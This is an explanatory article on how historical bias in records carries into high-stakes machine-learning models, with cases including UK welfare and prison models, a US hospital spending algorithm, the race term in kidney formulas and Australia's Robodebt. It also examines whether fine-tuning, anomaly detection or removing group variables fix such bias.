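# Bias from historical records in high-stakes machine learning, and whether fine-tuning and anomaly detection remove it

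## Records, models and what counts as unfair

In machine learning, historical bias is unfairness that existed in the world or in past decisions before a model was trained, and that remains in the records of those decisions. Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use models trained on such records to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or medical care, and whom to investigate for fraud. If loan officers turned down reliable borrowers because of where they lived, a model trained to imitate those decisions will tend to turn down reliable borrowers from the same areas.

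An organisation that already runs such a model rarely wants to discard it. Two remedies that let it keep the model are incremental fine-tuning, which trains the model further in small steps, and anomaly detection, a family of methods that flag cases that don't fit the pattern of the rest. To judge either remedy, a reader needs to know how training works and how people measure unfairness in the result.

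### How a model learns from past cases

Machine learning starts with an algorithm that "finds patterns in existing data", according to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The patterns form a statistical model that people can apply to new cases.

A bank that wants help screening loan applications might collect, say, 50,000 old ones. Each application has a row of facts that the bank knew at the time, called features, such as income, existing debts, years in the current job and postcode. Each row also has a recorded label, "repaid" or "defaulted", which is the outcome the bank would like to know in advance. Training typically starts with a formula whose weights, the numbers that set how much each feature counts, are more or less arbitrary. The training program predicts the labels for a batch of rows, compares its predictions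 with the recorded labels, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times.

The finished model turns a new applicant's features into a score, usually a number between 0 and 1 that the bank reads as the probability of repayment. The bank then chooses a threshold, which training does not supply. It might approve everyone at 0.8 or above and pass the rest to a loan officer. A stricter threshold means fewer bad loans but turns away more applicants who would have repaid.

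The recorded label can differ from the true outcome it stands for, and nothing in this procedure checks for that. Repayment is a fairly reliable label, although the bank knows it only for the people to whom it lent. Hiring labels are less reliable, because a label such as "suitable" is often just a recruiter's opinion. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's *Introduction* to their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* gives the example of a firm that defines a good employee by performance reviews, so that its data contain whatever biases the managers had. They argue that even "creditworthiness" is something lenders constructed for their own purposes, not a property that people have or lack. They expect past examples of human outcomes to "almost always reflect historical prejudices against certain social groups", and a model that learns the patterns in those examples will often learn the prejudices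 too.

That does not justify returning to unaided human judgment, which produced the records. The same chapter cites a 2002 study of mortgage lending by Gates, Perry and Zorn in which automated underwriting was more accurate than human underwriting and produced smaller racial disparities. A biased model can still be better than the people it replaces, so the choice of comparison matters.

### High stakes and high risk

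A high-stakes decision is one that can change the course of somebody's life. "High-risk", by contrast, is a legal category in the European Union, and *Annex III* of the AI Act lists the uses it covers. In employment, it covers systems that filter job applications, evaluate candidates or inform promotion and dismissal. It also covers credit scoring, with an exception for detecting financial fraud, and public authorities' use of AI to decide who is eligible for benefits and services, including healthcare, or to reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list also includes systems for triaging emergency patients, police tools that assess a person's risk of offending, and some uses in education, migration and the courts.

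A system on the list can be exempt from the category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it hardly affects the decision, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, according to the text of Article 6 that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Most of the models discussed here do profile people, meaning that they automatically evaluate someone's personal characteristics. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises them, a system stays in the category even if a person makes the final decision. The duties for systems in the category, some of which concern bias, were to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III.

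Britain has no comparable statute, and the Joint Committee called for one. Its members had heard of AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and Minority Ethnic people, and AI that flags workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. The committee also pointed to benefit fraud detection and predictive policing, according to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (2026).

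Two British systems are examples of such models. One is used in prisons in England and Wales. HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, a transparency record that the prison and probation service published in April 2025, describes a model built from about 45,000 past records. The model uses a prisoner's age, time in custody and history of assaults in custody to estimate how many violent incidents the prisoner is likely to be involved in over the next year. An estimate of 2 means that similar prisoners were involved in two on average. Staff see the estimate alongside other information, and it feeds into a tool they used for about 133,000 security-category decisions in the year to November 2024.

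The service reports that the model passed its bias tests, including one that checked whether two prisoners of similar age and similar history of violence got comparable estimates. In evidence to the committee's inquiry, the charity Prison Reform Trust (2025) objected that the service had published none of the analysis behind this. It also pointed out that ethnic minority and Muslim men, already over-represented in prison, are even more so in the higher security categories, and asked whether the information that staff enter into such tools is the cause. The test cannot settle that question, because it compares prisoners by their recorded histories. If officers write up some men's scuffles more readily than others', two men who behaved alike will have different records, and a model that gives comparable estimates for similar records can still give these two men different ones.

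The other system belongs to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Universal Credit, the main British welfare benefit. New claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. A classifier scores these requests for fraud, almost a million a year by the count in Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, a campaign group's report. According to the transparency record, the DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the features come from the claim and the recorded labels come from the outcomes of past advances. Requests with high scores go to an employee, who approves or declines them without being told that a model sent them. The direct yield is modest. The department's top official put it at about 7,000 rejected requests and under £5 million over three years, as reported in Civil Service World's *What is the cost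 of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

### Counting the errors

A model that either flags a case or leaves it alone can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. The grid that counts all four is called a confusion matrix. In a fraud check:

- a true positive is a fraudulent claim that the model flags;
- a false positive is an honest claim that it flags;
- a false negative is a fraudulent claim that it misses;
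- a true negative is an honest claim that it leaves alone.

"Positive" only means that the model selected the case. This is bad for the person in fraud detection but good in lending, where a positive is usually an approval. A false negative in lending is then a reliable borrower whom the bank refuses.

In this invented example, an agency checks 200 claims from each of two groups, and everyone knows which claims are fraudulent. In practice, this is never known.

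| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 15 | 15 |
| False positives | 9 | 45 |
| False negatives | 5 | 5 |
| True negatives | 171 | 135 |
| Selection rate (flagged ÷ everyone) | 24/200 = 12% | 60/200 = 30% |
| True-positive rate (flagged frauds ÷ all frauds) | 15/20 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% |
| False-positive rate (flagged honest claims ÷ all honest claims) | 9/180 = 5% | 45/180 = 25% |
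| False discovery rate (flagged honest claims ÷ all flagged) | 9/24 = 37.5% | 45/60 = 75% |

The two groups commit the same amount of fraud, and the model catches the same share of it in each, but an honest claimant in group B is five times as likely to be flagged as one in group A. The last two rows are easy to confuse. The false-positive rate is an honest claimant's chance of being flagged, while the false discovery rate is the share of an investigator's flagged files that belong to honest claimants.

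Definitions of fairness differ in which rows of this table must be equal across groups. Demographic parity requires the same selection rate in every group. Equal opportunity requires the same true-positive rate; in lending, this means that people who would repay have the same chance of approval whichever group they belong to. Equalized odds requires the same true-positive and false-positive rates. The invented model satisfies equal opportunity but fails the other two, so an auditor who reported only the true-positive rate would find no disparity. An agency cannot solve this by requiring equality on every row, because the measures generally conflict when groups actually differ in how often the outcome occurs.

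Real audits have less information to work with. The DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups on two rates: the share of requests that the model flagged (the selection rate) and the share of those flags that a caseworker confirmed (100% minus the false discovery rate). The department divides one group's rate by that of a comparison group and calls the result notable if it falls outside the range from 0.80 to 1.25. The invented model falls outside this range on both measures, since group B's selection rate is 2.5 times group A's and its confirmation rate is 0.4 times group A's.

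The department found a milder version of the same pattern in its own figures for April 2024 to March 2025. The model flagged claimants under 35 more often than those aged 35 to 44, and caseworkers also confirmed those flags more often, which the department took as a sign that the model worked. In some other age groups, the flags were more frequent but less often correct. The model was also more likely to flag non-UK nationals than UK nationals, although caseworkers turned down flagged requests from both groups at the same rate. The department saw "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept the model in service and promised to retrain it. It noted that honest people whom the model flags wait a median of one extra day for their money.

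This result is tentative. Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department could measure, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its questions about the others, including race. The result also depends on counting a flag as correct if a caseworker then refuses the advance. Caseworkers do not know which cases the model sent, so they cannot simply defer to it, but a refusal is still a label that a caseworker recorded. If caseworkers are quicker to disbelieve some claimants, their refusals will make the model's flags on those claimants look accurate.

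### Two remedies, each with two uses

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further, usually on a smaller dataset. This adjusts the model's existing weights instead of learning them from scratch. Incremental fine-tuning does this in small steps as new data arrive.

Organisations fine-tune models for different reasons. In routine updating, they train a deployed model on newly collected records so that it stays accurate as wages rise and fraudsters change their methods. In corrective fine-tuning, they choose the data or the training objective to reduce a disparity. A bank might continue training on files whose labels reviewers have corrected, or add a penalty that grows when error rates differ between groups. The computation can be nearly identical, but the two differ in where the examples come from and what the training optimises for. If the new records come from the same offices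 and habits as the old, there is no particular reason to expect routine updating to reduce bias.

The DWP retrains its model when performance drops significantly or when a fairness assessment finds disparities. (Retraining can mean fine-tuning or starting over.) In 2025 it expected a single retraining to address both problems, reasoning that a model better aligned with fraud risk would also show smaller disparities. That is plausible if the disparities come from the model's own mistakes, but a closer fit to the labels will preserve any disparities that come from the labels themselves.

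Anomaly detection estimates what is normal in a dataset, measures how far each case departs from it and flags the cases that depart furthest. Banks use it, for example, to hold up a card payment from a country where the customer has never shopped. Unlike the DWP's classifier, many anomaly detectors need no recorded labels.

An agency can use an anomaly detector to flag unusual claims or tax returns for an investigator. A flag means at least a delay and some awkward questions for the person, even though an unusual claim or return may be honest. A developer can also run the detector on the training records, which is called label-error detection. If one job application is labelled "unsuitable" and nearly all similar ones are labelled "suitable", the unusual label may reflect a recruiter's mistake or prejudice, and a reviewer can correct it before a model learns from it.

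All these methods can change the figures in an audit, which is easy to do without helping anyone. The managers of the invented agency could close the gap between the groups by lowering the threshold for group A until the model flags 36 more people there, all of them honest. Group A would then have 45 false positives, the same as group B, and every rate in the table would be equal across the groups. The model would satisfy demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but 36 people in group A would be worse off and no one in group B would be better off.

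Real corrections are seldom that crude, and some do help the people whom the old model treated unfairly. But the agency at least knew which claims were honest. Most organisations have only the records they suspect are biased, so they may not be able to tell whether a remedy that lowers a measured disparity has also reduced the unfairness.

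## What historical bias is, and how it differs from a wrong assumption

An organisation that suspects a problem with its records needs to identify the fault, because a fix for one fault may not correct another. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, give the example of two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men, so she collects many more pictures of women and the detector improves. Her colleague's model rarely rates women as suitable for a job, so he adds many more records of women, but the results don't change. The extra pictures helped because the smile detector had been trained on too few pictures of women. The job model had learned from ratings by people who marked women down, and the added records contained more of those ratings.

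In Suresh and Guttag's framework, historical bias is the problem that remains even when the measurements and the sample are perfect. A model that learns from such data can still give results that people do not want, because of how the world is or used to be. In 2018 women held 5% of the chief executive posts at Fortune 500 companies, so an image search for "CEO" would have been accurate if 5% of the pictures showed women. Suresh and Guttag leave it to the people affected, among others, to judge whether such results would also be harmful. Google decided to show more women. No statistical test can detect historical bias in this sense, because the complaint is about the world that the records describe.

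Many people use "historical bias" more broadly, to include prejudiced past decisions. The broader sense is useful for describing where an unfairness came from, but less useful for choosing a remedy, because it covers problems that need different remedies.

### Four faults and one test

Suppose a bank finds that its model approves fewer applicants from group B than from group A. Here are four invented explanations:

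- Unfair world: employers have long underpaid people in group B, who therefore default more often, and the bank's files record this correctly.
- Label bias: clerks wrote "defaulted" when a borrower in group B missed two payments, but let borrowers in group A off with a phone call.
- Missing records: the bank used to refuse most applicants from group B, so it doesn't know whether they would have repaid (selective labels), or few of them ever applied (under-representation).
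- Wrong assumption: the bank wants to know who will repay, but trained its model to predict who pays on time, believing that the two are the same. People in group B more often have irregular wages, so they pay late, and in full.

We can sort these problems by what would change if every record were correct and complete. The clerks' false defaults would disappear and the missing outcomes would be filled in, so better records would fix label bias and missing records. But the underpaid borrowers would still default more often, and the late payers would still be late. "Complete" here means only that everyone has a correct entry in each field the bank chose to use. It doesn't mean that the bank knows everything worth knowing, because then it wouldn't need a stand-in for repayment.

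An unfair world and a wrong assumption cause different problems, even with perfect records. When the world is unfair, the model still predicts what the bank wanted to know, and the dispute is over what a lender should do with a true prediction. A wrong assumption produces a model that is excellent at predicting lateness when the bank wanted to know something else.

Suresh and Guttag formalize part of this by describing the making of a dataset as a chain of functions. The function *s* picks people from the population, *r* turns their true features into recorded ones, and *t* does the same for their outcomes. Collecting more data changes only *s*, so it could not fix the hiring engineer's problem, which was in *t*.

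These categories can overlap. If supervisors watch one group of factory workers more closely, they will record more of that group's mistakes. Every entry is right, but more of the other group's mistakes are missing, so if a model is trained as though unrecorded mistakes never happened, some of its labels are also wrong. Papers also use the terms differently. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* and *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* both use "label bias" for a badly chosen target, which the list above counts as a wrong assumption. Suresh and Guttag put both false entries and badly chosen targets under "measurement bias". The distinction is useful because a reviewer can correct false entries, but doing so won't fix a badly chosen target.

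### Spending as a measure of medical need

The best-known case of a badly chosen target is a commercial model that American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied it in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). The model used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not their race, to predict the cost of their care the following year. The hospital used this prediction as a score for medical need. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered those above the 55th.

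The researchers had scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, so they could compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, anaemia and kidney failure.

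The model predicted spending well. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost $35,541 and White patients $34,059. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. The researchers point to obstacles such as transport and time off work, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors perceive Black patients. If less money is spent on Black patients who are equally sick, an accurate prediction of spending will understate their need.

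In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers did not retrain a model, and they used actual illness counts to make the swaps, which a model would have to predict in advance.

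For a separate experiment they did train new models, three of them, on two-thirds of the data. The models differed only in their target. This is how each one's top 3% of patients looked in the remaining third:

| Target of the model | Black patients among those selected | Share of all spending they account for | Share of all active chronic conditions they account for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
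| Avoidable spending (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, and the selected group also had more of the illness the programme is meant to manage, but the forecast of spending was less accurate. The manufacturer then repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A target that combined health with spending cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. The reduction was measured on stored data, and the paper describes using the new target in practice as a plan.

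Doctors had done little to correct the scores. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing patients at random within each band of scores, at the same rates as doctors did, would have given 18.3%, and the difference could be due to chance. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%.

The bills were not at fault, since a perfect set would have produced the same scores. The error was a wrong assumption, but it caused harm only because the bills reflected unfair conditions. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* adds that a conventional validity check would have accepted spending as a reliable measure. The new target improves the choice of patients but does not make access to care more equal. It may also carry some label bias, since people who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses.

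Software can help compare targets. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports a method that could identify the less biased target in this kind of data from a sample of 1,024 patients. But the method compared only total spending, avoidable spending and chronic conditions, which were chosen by people who already doubted that spending was the right thing to predict.

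### Race in a kidney formula

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the level of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. A formula converts this level into an estimated filtration rate (eGFR), and a lower rate means worse kidney function. *Impact of Removing Race Coefficient from Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimation Equations* explains that the 2009 version of one standard formula multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. If two patients of the same age and sex had the same creatinine level, and the formula gave 18 for the one who was not Black, it would give 20.9 for the one who was. An American transplant candidate needs a rate of 20 or below to start building up waiting time, so only the patient who was not Black could start.

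The assumption that a yes-or-no entry for race carries fixed information about a person's body had evidence behind it, and people still disagree about whether it was wrong. *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment* defends it on the ground that a given estimate from the 2009 formula corresponded to essentially the same measured kidney function in Black and other patients, which is not true of the formula that replaced it. By contrast, *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* followed Black patients with kidney disease and found that the race term raised their estimates by 4.8 on average. Without the term, their estimates reached the transplant threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner. Near that threshold, estimates with the race term were also further from measured kidney function, although an earlier study of the same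 patients had found that they were closer across the whole range.

These findings can all be true, because a multiplier can fit well on average but badly at the one level where it determines who joins a transplant waiting list. The case against the race term is therefore strongest for transplants and weaker as a general claim about accuracy.

A task force set up by two American kidney organisations considered 26 ways of estimating kidney function, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, and in 2021 recommended dropping race. Researchers fitted a new formula without race rather than just deleting the race multiplier from the old one. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimates that deleting it would have raised the share of Black adults counted as having chronic kidney disease from 5.8% to 10.4%, or about 981,000 more people. *A Single-Center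 Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that on 27 July 2022 the national transplant network banned formulas with a race term.

The new formula did not restore the waiting time that candidates had already lost. Since January 2023, transplant programmes have had to identify Black candidates whose rate was above 20 with the race term but would have been 20 or below without it, and backdate their waiting time, according to SRTR (2024), the US registry of transplant recipients. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* summarises a study by Khazanchi and colleagues, which found that 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time by June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. Epocrates' *Race-neutral kidney function policy boosts transplant access for Black patients* (2026) reports that the study linked the policy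 to 5.3 additional transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, at least in the short term.

The fault was in the multiplier, so more accurate blood tests would not have helped these patients. Years of using it had also put late dates into the waiting lists, and those dates needed a separate correction. A model trained on the old lists today would learn from the late dates, even if it had no race term.

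### Robodebt

A system can rest on a wrong assumption without using machine learning. Robodebt, which the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid benefits, used a fixed rule that a clerk could have applied on paper. People on benefits reported their earnings every fortnight. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the system took a person's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's fortnights, and compared the average with what the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to show that their reports were right. If they didn't, the agency demanded money back.

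Suppose a woman earns A$2,400 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then stops work to study and claims a student benefit for the next 13. She correctly reports no earnings while she studies, and the tax office correctly records A$31,200 for the year. Averaging that total over 26 fortnights gives A$1,200 each, so she wrongly appears to have hidden A$1,200 in every fortnight she received the benefit, and to owe a debt.

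Deanna Amato, whose test case led the government to admit in 2019 that the scheme was unlawful, had worked and then studied in this way. Few people on benefits had the steady pay that averaging requires, so the rule could harm casual workers without anyone being prejudiced against them. The policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed government data for the royal commission on the scheme and gave the results in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Among people with earnings, under 3% of those on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over the year.

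The royal commission found that the department in charge of welfare policy had advised that averaging was unlawful, and that the proposal that went to cabinet did not mention averaging. The Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while they prepared the cabinet submission, and that another had misled the ombudsman in 2017. The ombudsman cleared the scheme that April, and it ran for more than two years afterwards. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 people in June 2026, and that the scheme cost the government more than A$2.4 billion in total.

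The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies document the basis for their assumptions and open their rules and algorithms to independent experts. These measures guard against a wrong assumption better than cleaning data does, because an auditor could have checked every tax record and fortnightly report without finding a mistake.

### Should recorded differences be taken at face value?

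In the invented cases above, someone knew whether the clerks had been harsher on group B. Usually an organisation sees only that the groups differ in its records, and has to make an assumption about why. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) shows what follows from two common assumptions. It distinguishes the "construct space", which contains the traits one would like to base a decision on, such as a college applicant's perseverance, from the "observed space", which contains what one can observe, such as the applicant's answers to a survey about perseverance.

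One assumption is "what you see is what you get". Let *d*(*p*, *q*) be how far apart two people really are in the relevant traits, and *d′*(*p*, *q*) how far apart they are in the records. The assumption is that |*d*(*p*, *q*) − *d′*(*p*, *q*)| ≤ ε for every pair of people, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. The other assumption, "we're all equal", is that the distribution of true traits in one group is within ε of the distribution in any other. The distance between the distributions is the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the members of one group would have to shift, on average, to make its distribution match the other's.

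If the records show a large gap between groups, at least one of these assumptions is false. Both can be false, when a real difference exists and the records exaggerate it.

Each assumption justifies a different kind of rule. If records can be trusted, people with similar records can be treated alike, because they really are similar. Even then, a yes-or-no decision can't be perfectly fair, because two nearly identical people can fall on either side of the line. If the groups are equal, giving each group the same spread of decisions is free of discrimination, whatever the records look like. The first rule does harm when the records are skewed, because it passes the skew on to the people being compared. The second does harm when the groups really differ, because it gives the better-qualified group worse decisions than its members' abilities warrant.

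Taking records at face value makes most sense when they come from an instrument and the decision has to fit a person's present condition. For example, at the hospital Obermeyer and colleagues studied, Black patients had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, against 1.2 for White patients. Somebody who assumed that the groups were equally healthy would have wanted equal selection rates. By that standard the model already favoured Black patients, who made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those who qualified automatically. The researchers found the bias against Black patients by trusting the illness records, after the hospital had wrongly treated spending records as a measure of illness.

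The presumption of equality is more convincing where people used discretion in making the records, or where the measuring instrument has a known fault. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions in the SAT, an American college entrance test, work differently for African-American candidates, so the scores may not measure their ability accurately. A college can also presume equality for moral reasons, whether or not the groups actually differ. For example, the groups might differ at 18 because one went to worse schools, and the college might decide not to hold this against applicants. Another college might want only the students who have achieved most by the time they apply, so the two would need different rules even if they agreed about every score.

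More data of the same kind can't show whether a recorded difference between groups is real or the result of biased judgments. Suppose a firm's recruiters rated 30% of group A and 20% of group B as suitable. They may have been right, or 30% of each group may have been suitable and the recruiters rated a third of the suitable people in group B as unsuitable. Both explanations can produce identical records, and more ratings by the same recruiters would fit both equally well. The firm would need evidence from outside the ratings, such as supervisors' reports on some rejected candidates who were given a trial. Those reports could also be biased, though that might be easier to check.

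Researchers who build fairness methods face the same limit. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which presents a method for compromising between conflicting fairness measures, acknowledges that the available data usually can't fully show whether recorded outcomes match the true ones. The method can correct for bias in how the features were measured only if they do match. *The Flawed Foundations of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) criticizes Friedler and colleagues' model for defining structural bias by comparing the records with an unknowable space. The space is unknowable, but without it there would be no way to say that a record is wrong about a person.

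The dispute extends to the definition of historical bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines it as a variable's dependence on a sensitive characteristic when "in principle it should not" depend on it, and says it is present only if one first assumes that the groups are equal. Anyone who uses the term therefore makes that assumption, but may still think the records are accurate. Suppose a bank's records show that group B defaults more often. If the bank blames employers who underpaid group B, it accepts the records and considers the conditions behind them unfair. If it blames how its own clerks recorded defaults, it considers the records wrong, and only then does it have a reason to change their labels.

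## How bias in the records becomes bias in the predictions

Suppose that a firm has records of 1,000 past applicants from group A and 1,000 from group B, and that 500 people in each group were truly suitable for the job. The firm's reviewers distrusted certain postcodes. Nobody in A lived in them, but 400 people in B did, and half of those 400 were suitable. The reviewers recorded all 500 suitable applicants in A as suitable, but only 300 in B, because they rejected the 200 who lived in the distrusted postcodes. They also rejected every unsuitable applicant in both groups.

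The firm trains a model on these decisions. Test results and work history show which applicants are qualified, and the postcode shows which of them the reviewers rejected anyway, so the model can learn to reproduce the decisions perfectly. It approves every qualified applicant except those from the distrusted postcodes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly suitable | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded as suitable | 500 | 300 |
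| Approved by the model | 500 | 300 |
| True-positive rate, against the records | 500/500 = 100% | 300/300 = 100% |
| False-positive rate, against the records | 0/500 = 0% | 0/700 = 0% |
| True-positive rate, against the truth | 500/500 = 100% | 300/500 = 60% |
| Selection rate | 500/1,000 = 50% | 300/1,000 = 30% |

An auditor who compares the predictions with the recorded labels will find no errors in either group. Measured against those labels, the model satisfies both equal opportunity and equalized odds, yet it rejects 40% of the suitable people in B and none in A. The auditor misses this because the labels are the same decisions that the model copied.

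The ratio of the selection rates is 0.6, well below the 0.80 at which the Department for Work and Pensions would call a difference notable. But the ratio doesn't show why the rates differ. If the job starts at five in the morning and nobody from those postcodes can get there in time, the reviewers were right to reject the 200, and the model is right to do the same.

Equal selection rates would be little evidence that the records are unbiased either. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives a case in which two faults in the records cancel out. In round numbers, a group has 1,000 applicants, of whom 250 are suitable. Reviewers wrongly reject 125 of those, and the firm loses the files of 500 of the 750 unsuitable applicants. Of the 500 files left, 125 are marked suitable, which is 25%, the same as the true rate.

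Breaking the errors down by cause doesn't help either. In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag split the gap between two groups' error rates into three parts, which come from a model too rigid to fit one group, too few examples of that group, and outcomes that the available features can't fully predict. More examples can shrink the second part, and more features can shrink the third. All three parts are zero in both groups when measured against the firm's records. The paper expressly excludes historical bias in labels from its method's scope.

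### Deleting the group variable

A firm worried about discrimination might delete the column that records each applicant's group. In the example, this does not change the predictions, because the model's rule uses only qualifications and postcodes. The postcode is a proxy for group, so the rule still reproduces the reviewers' bias.

Deleting the group column can even reduce the measured disparity while helping nobody. Suppose that 50 of the suitable people in A also live in the distrusted postcodes, and that the reviewers accepted them. The records then contain 250 qualified people from those postcodes, 200 of them rejected, and without the group column the model makes the fewest errors by rejecting all 250. It now accepts 90% of the suitable people in A and still 60% of those in B. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 30 only because the model rejects 50 more suitable people in A.

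Several weak proxies together can reveal as much about a person's group as one strong proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures proxy strength by training a second classifier to predict each person's group from all the other features. The classifier's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random group member above a random non-member. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%.

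A job or university application can reveal the applicant's gender even when gender is left out of the data. In *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy. They left gender out and converted the CVs, essays, references and transcripts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes from text. A classifier still recovered gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. After the researchers removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender, the AUC was 81.3%.

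To see what this does to predictions, they took the admissions officers' scores, which run from 4 to 20, as the truth. They then raised men's scores by *b* points on average, lowered women's by the same amount, and trained a model on the result. Finally they used language models to rewrite each application in a male and a female version, and compared the model's predictions for the two. For this setting they derived a formula:

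predicted advantage of the male version = −0.64 + 2*b* × 0.91

The 2*b* is the gap the researchers added to the records. The 0.91 is how much a classifier's confidence that an applicant is male rises when it is given the male version, so it measures how much the embeddings reveal about gender. At *b* = 2.5, the records favour men by 5 points and the formula gives a predicted advantage of about 3.9, even though the model was not given a gender column. If the embeddings had revealed nothing about gender, the added gap would not have affected the predicted advantage.

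A model trained on the original scores slightly favoured the female versions (−0.64), even though the scores showed no significant gender gap among applicants with similar qualifications. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed some relevant qualification that is more common among women, and that the model used signs of gender in its place. So a skewed model doesn't prove that the records were skewed. They say the same effect could explain why an internal Amazon hiring model marked down CVs containing the word "women's", which people usually blame on biased hiring data.

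They had more success when they chose the model's inputs than when they tried to remove gender from the applications. They worked with the admissions staff to draw up 396 measures of things that officers consider relevant, such as grades in particular kinds of course, and had a language model score each application on them. These scores revealed little about gender, with an AUC of 61.7%, and models trained on them gave male versions almost no advantage at any level of added bias. The firm in the example could likewise leave out the postcode, but it would need to know that postcodes were the problem, and nothing else in the files could reveal them. The 396 measures directly record whether applicants studied economics, business or engineering, and when the researchers instead added a bias towards these graduates, the quality of the chosen class fell as the bias grew.

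The models that used the embeddings predicted the biased scores more accurately than the model that used only the 396 measures, but they predicted the true scores less accurately. A university that had only the biased scores would therefore have wrongly preferred the models that used the embeddings.

### Ranking for scarce places

When an organisation ranks people and takes only the highest scorers, a modest bias in the scores can become a large bias in who is selected. Suppose true scores in both groups follow the same bell curve, but reviewers mark everyone in group B down by half a standard deviation (the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread).

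| Share of A above the cutoff | Share of B above the cutoff | B's rate as a share of A's |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31% | 0.62 |
| 16% | 6.7% | 0.42 |
| 2.3% | 0.6% | 0.27 |

The reviewers deduct the same amount from B's scores in the last row as in the first. Because few people have very high scores, that deduction removes a larger share of those who would have cleared a high cutoff.

Isley and colleagues found the same effect when they admitted the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. As the added advantage for men grew, the share of women fell steeply, reaching practically zero at *b* = 2.5, a 5-point gap. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because weaker men replaced stronger women. A 5-point gap is extreme when most applicants score between 10 and 17, but the share of women was already falling at gaps well below that.

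A fixed cutoff can exclude an entire group. If the records miss a quarter of group B's repayments, even a borrower in B who is certain to repay gets a score of 0.75, and a bank that requires 0.8 refuses everyone in the group. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) simulated this kind of error with American credit scores by lowering the recorded repayment rates of Black borrowers by a constant factor. Even at fairly low levels of bias, a lender maximising its expected profit turned down every Black borrower.

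### When a fairness rule can recover the truth

Some biased records still contain enough information to undo the bias. Suppose that the reviewers in the first example had rejected 200 suitable people in B at random, whatever their postcode. No feature would then separate these 200 from the other 300 suitable people in B. A model that minimises its errors against the records would approve all 500, because the records show most of them as approved, and so would correct the reviewers' mistakes. An auditor who trusted the records would count these corrections as errors and calculate a false positive rate of 29% in B (200 of the 700 people recorded as unsuitable), against zero in A.

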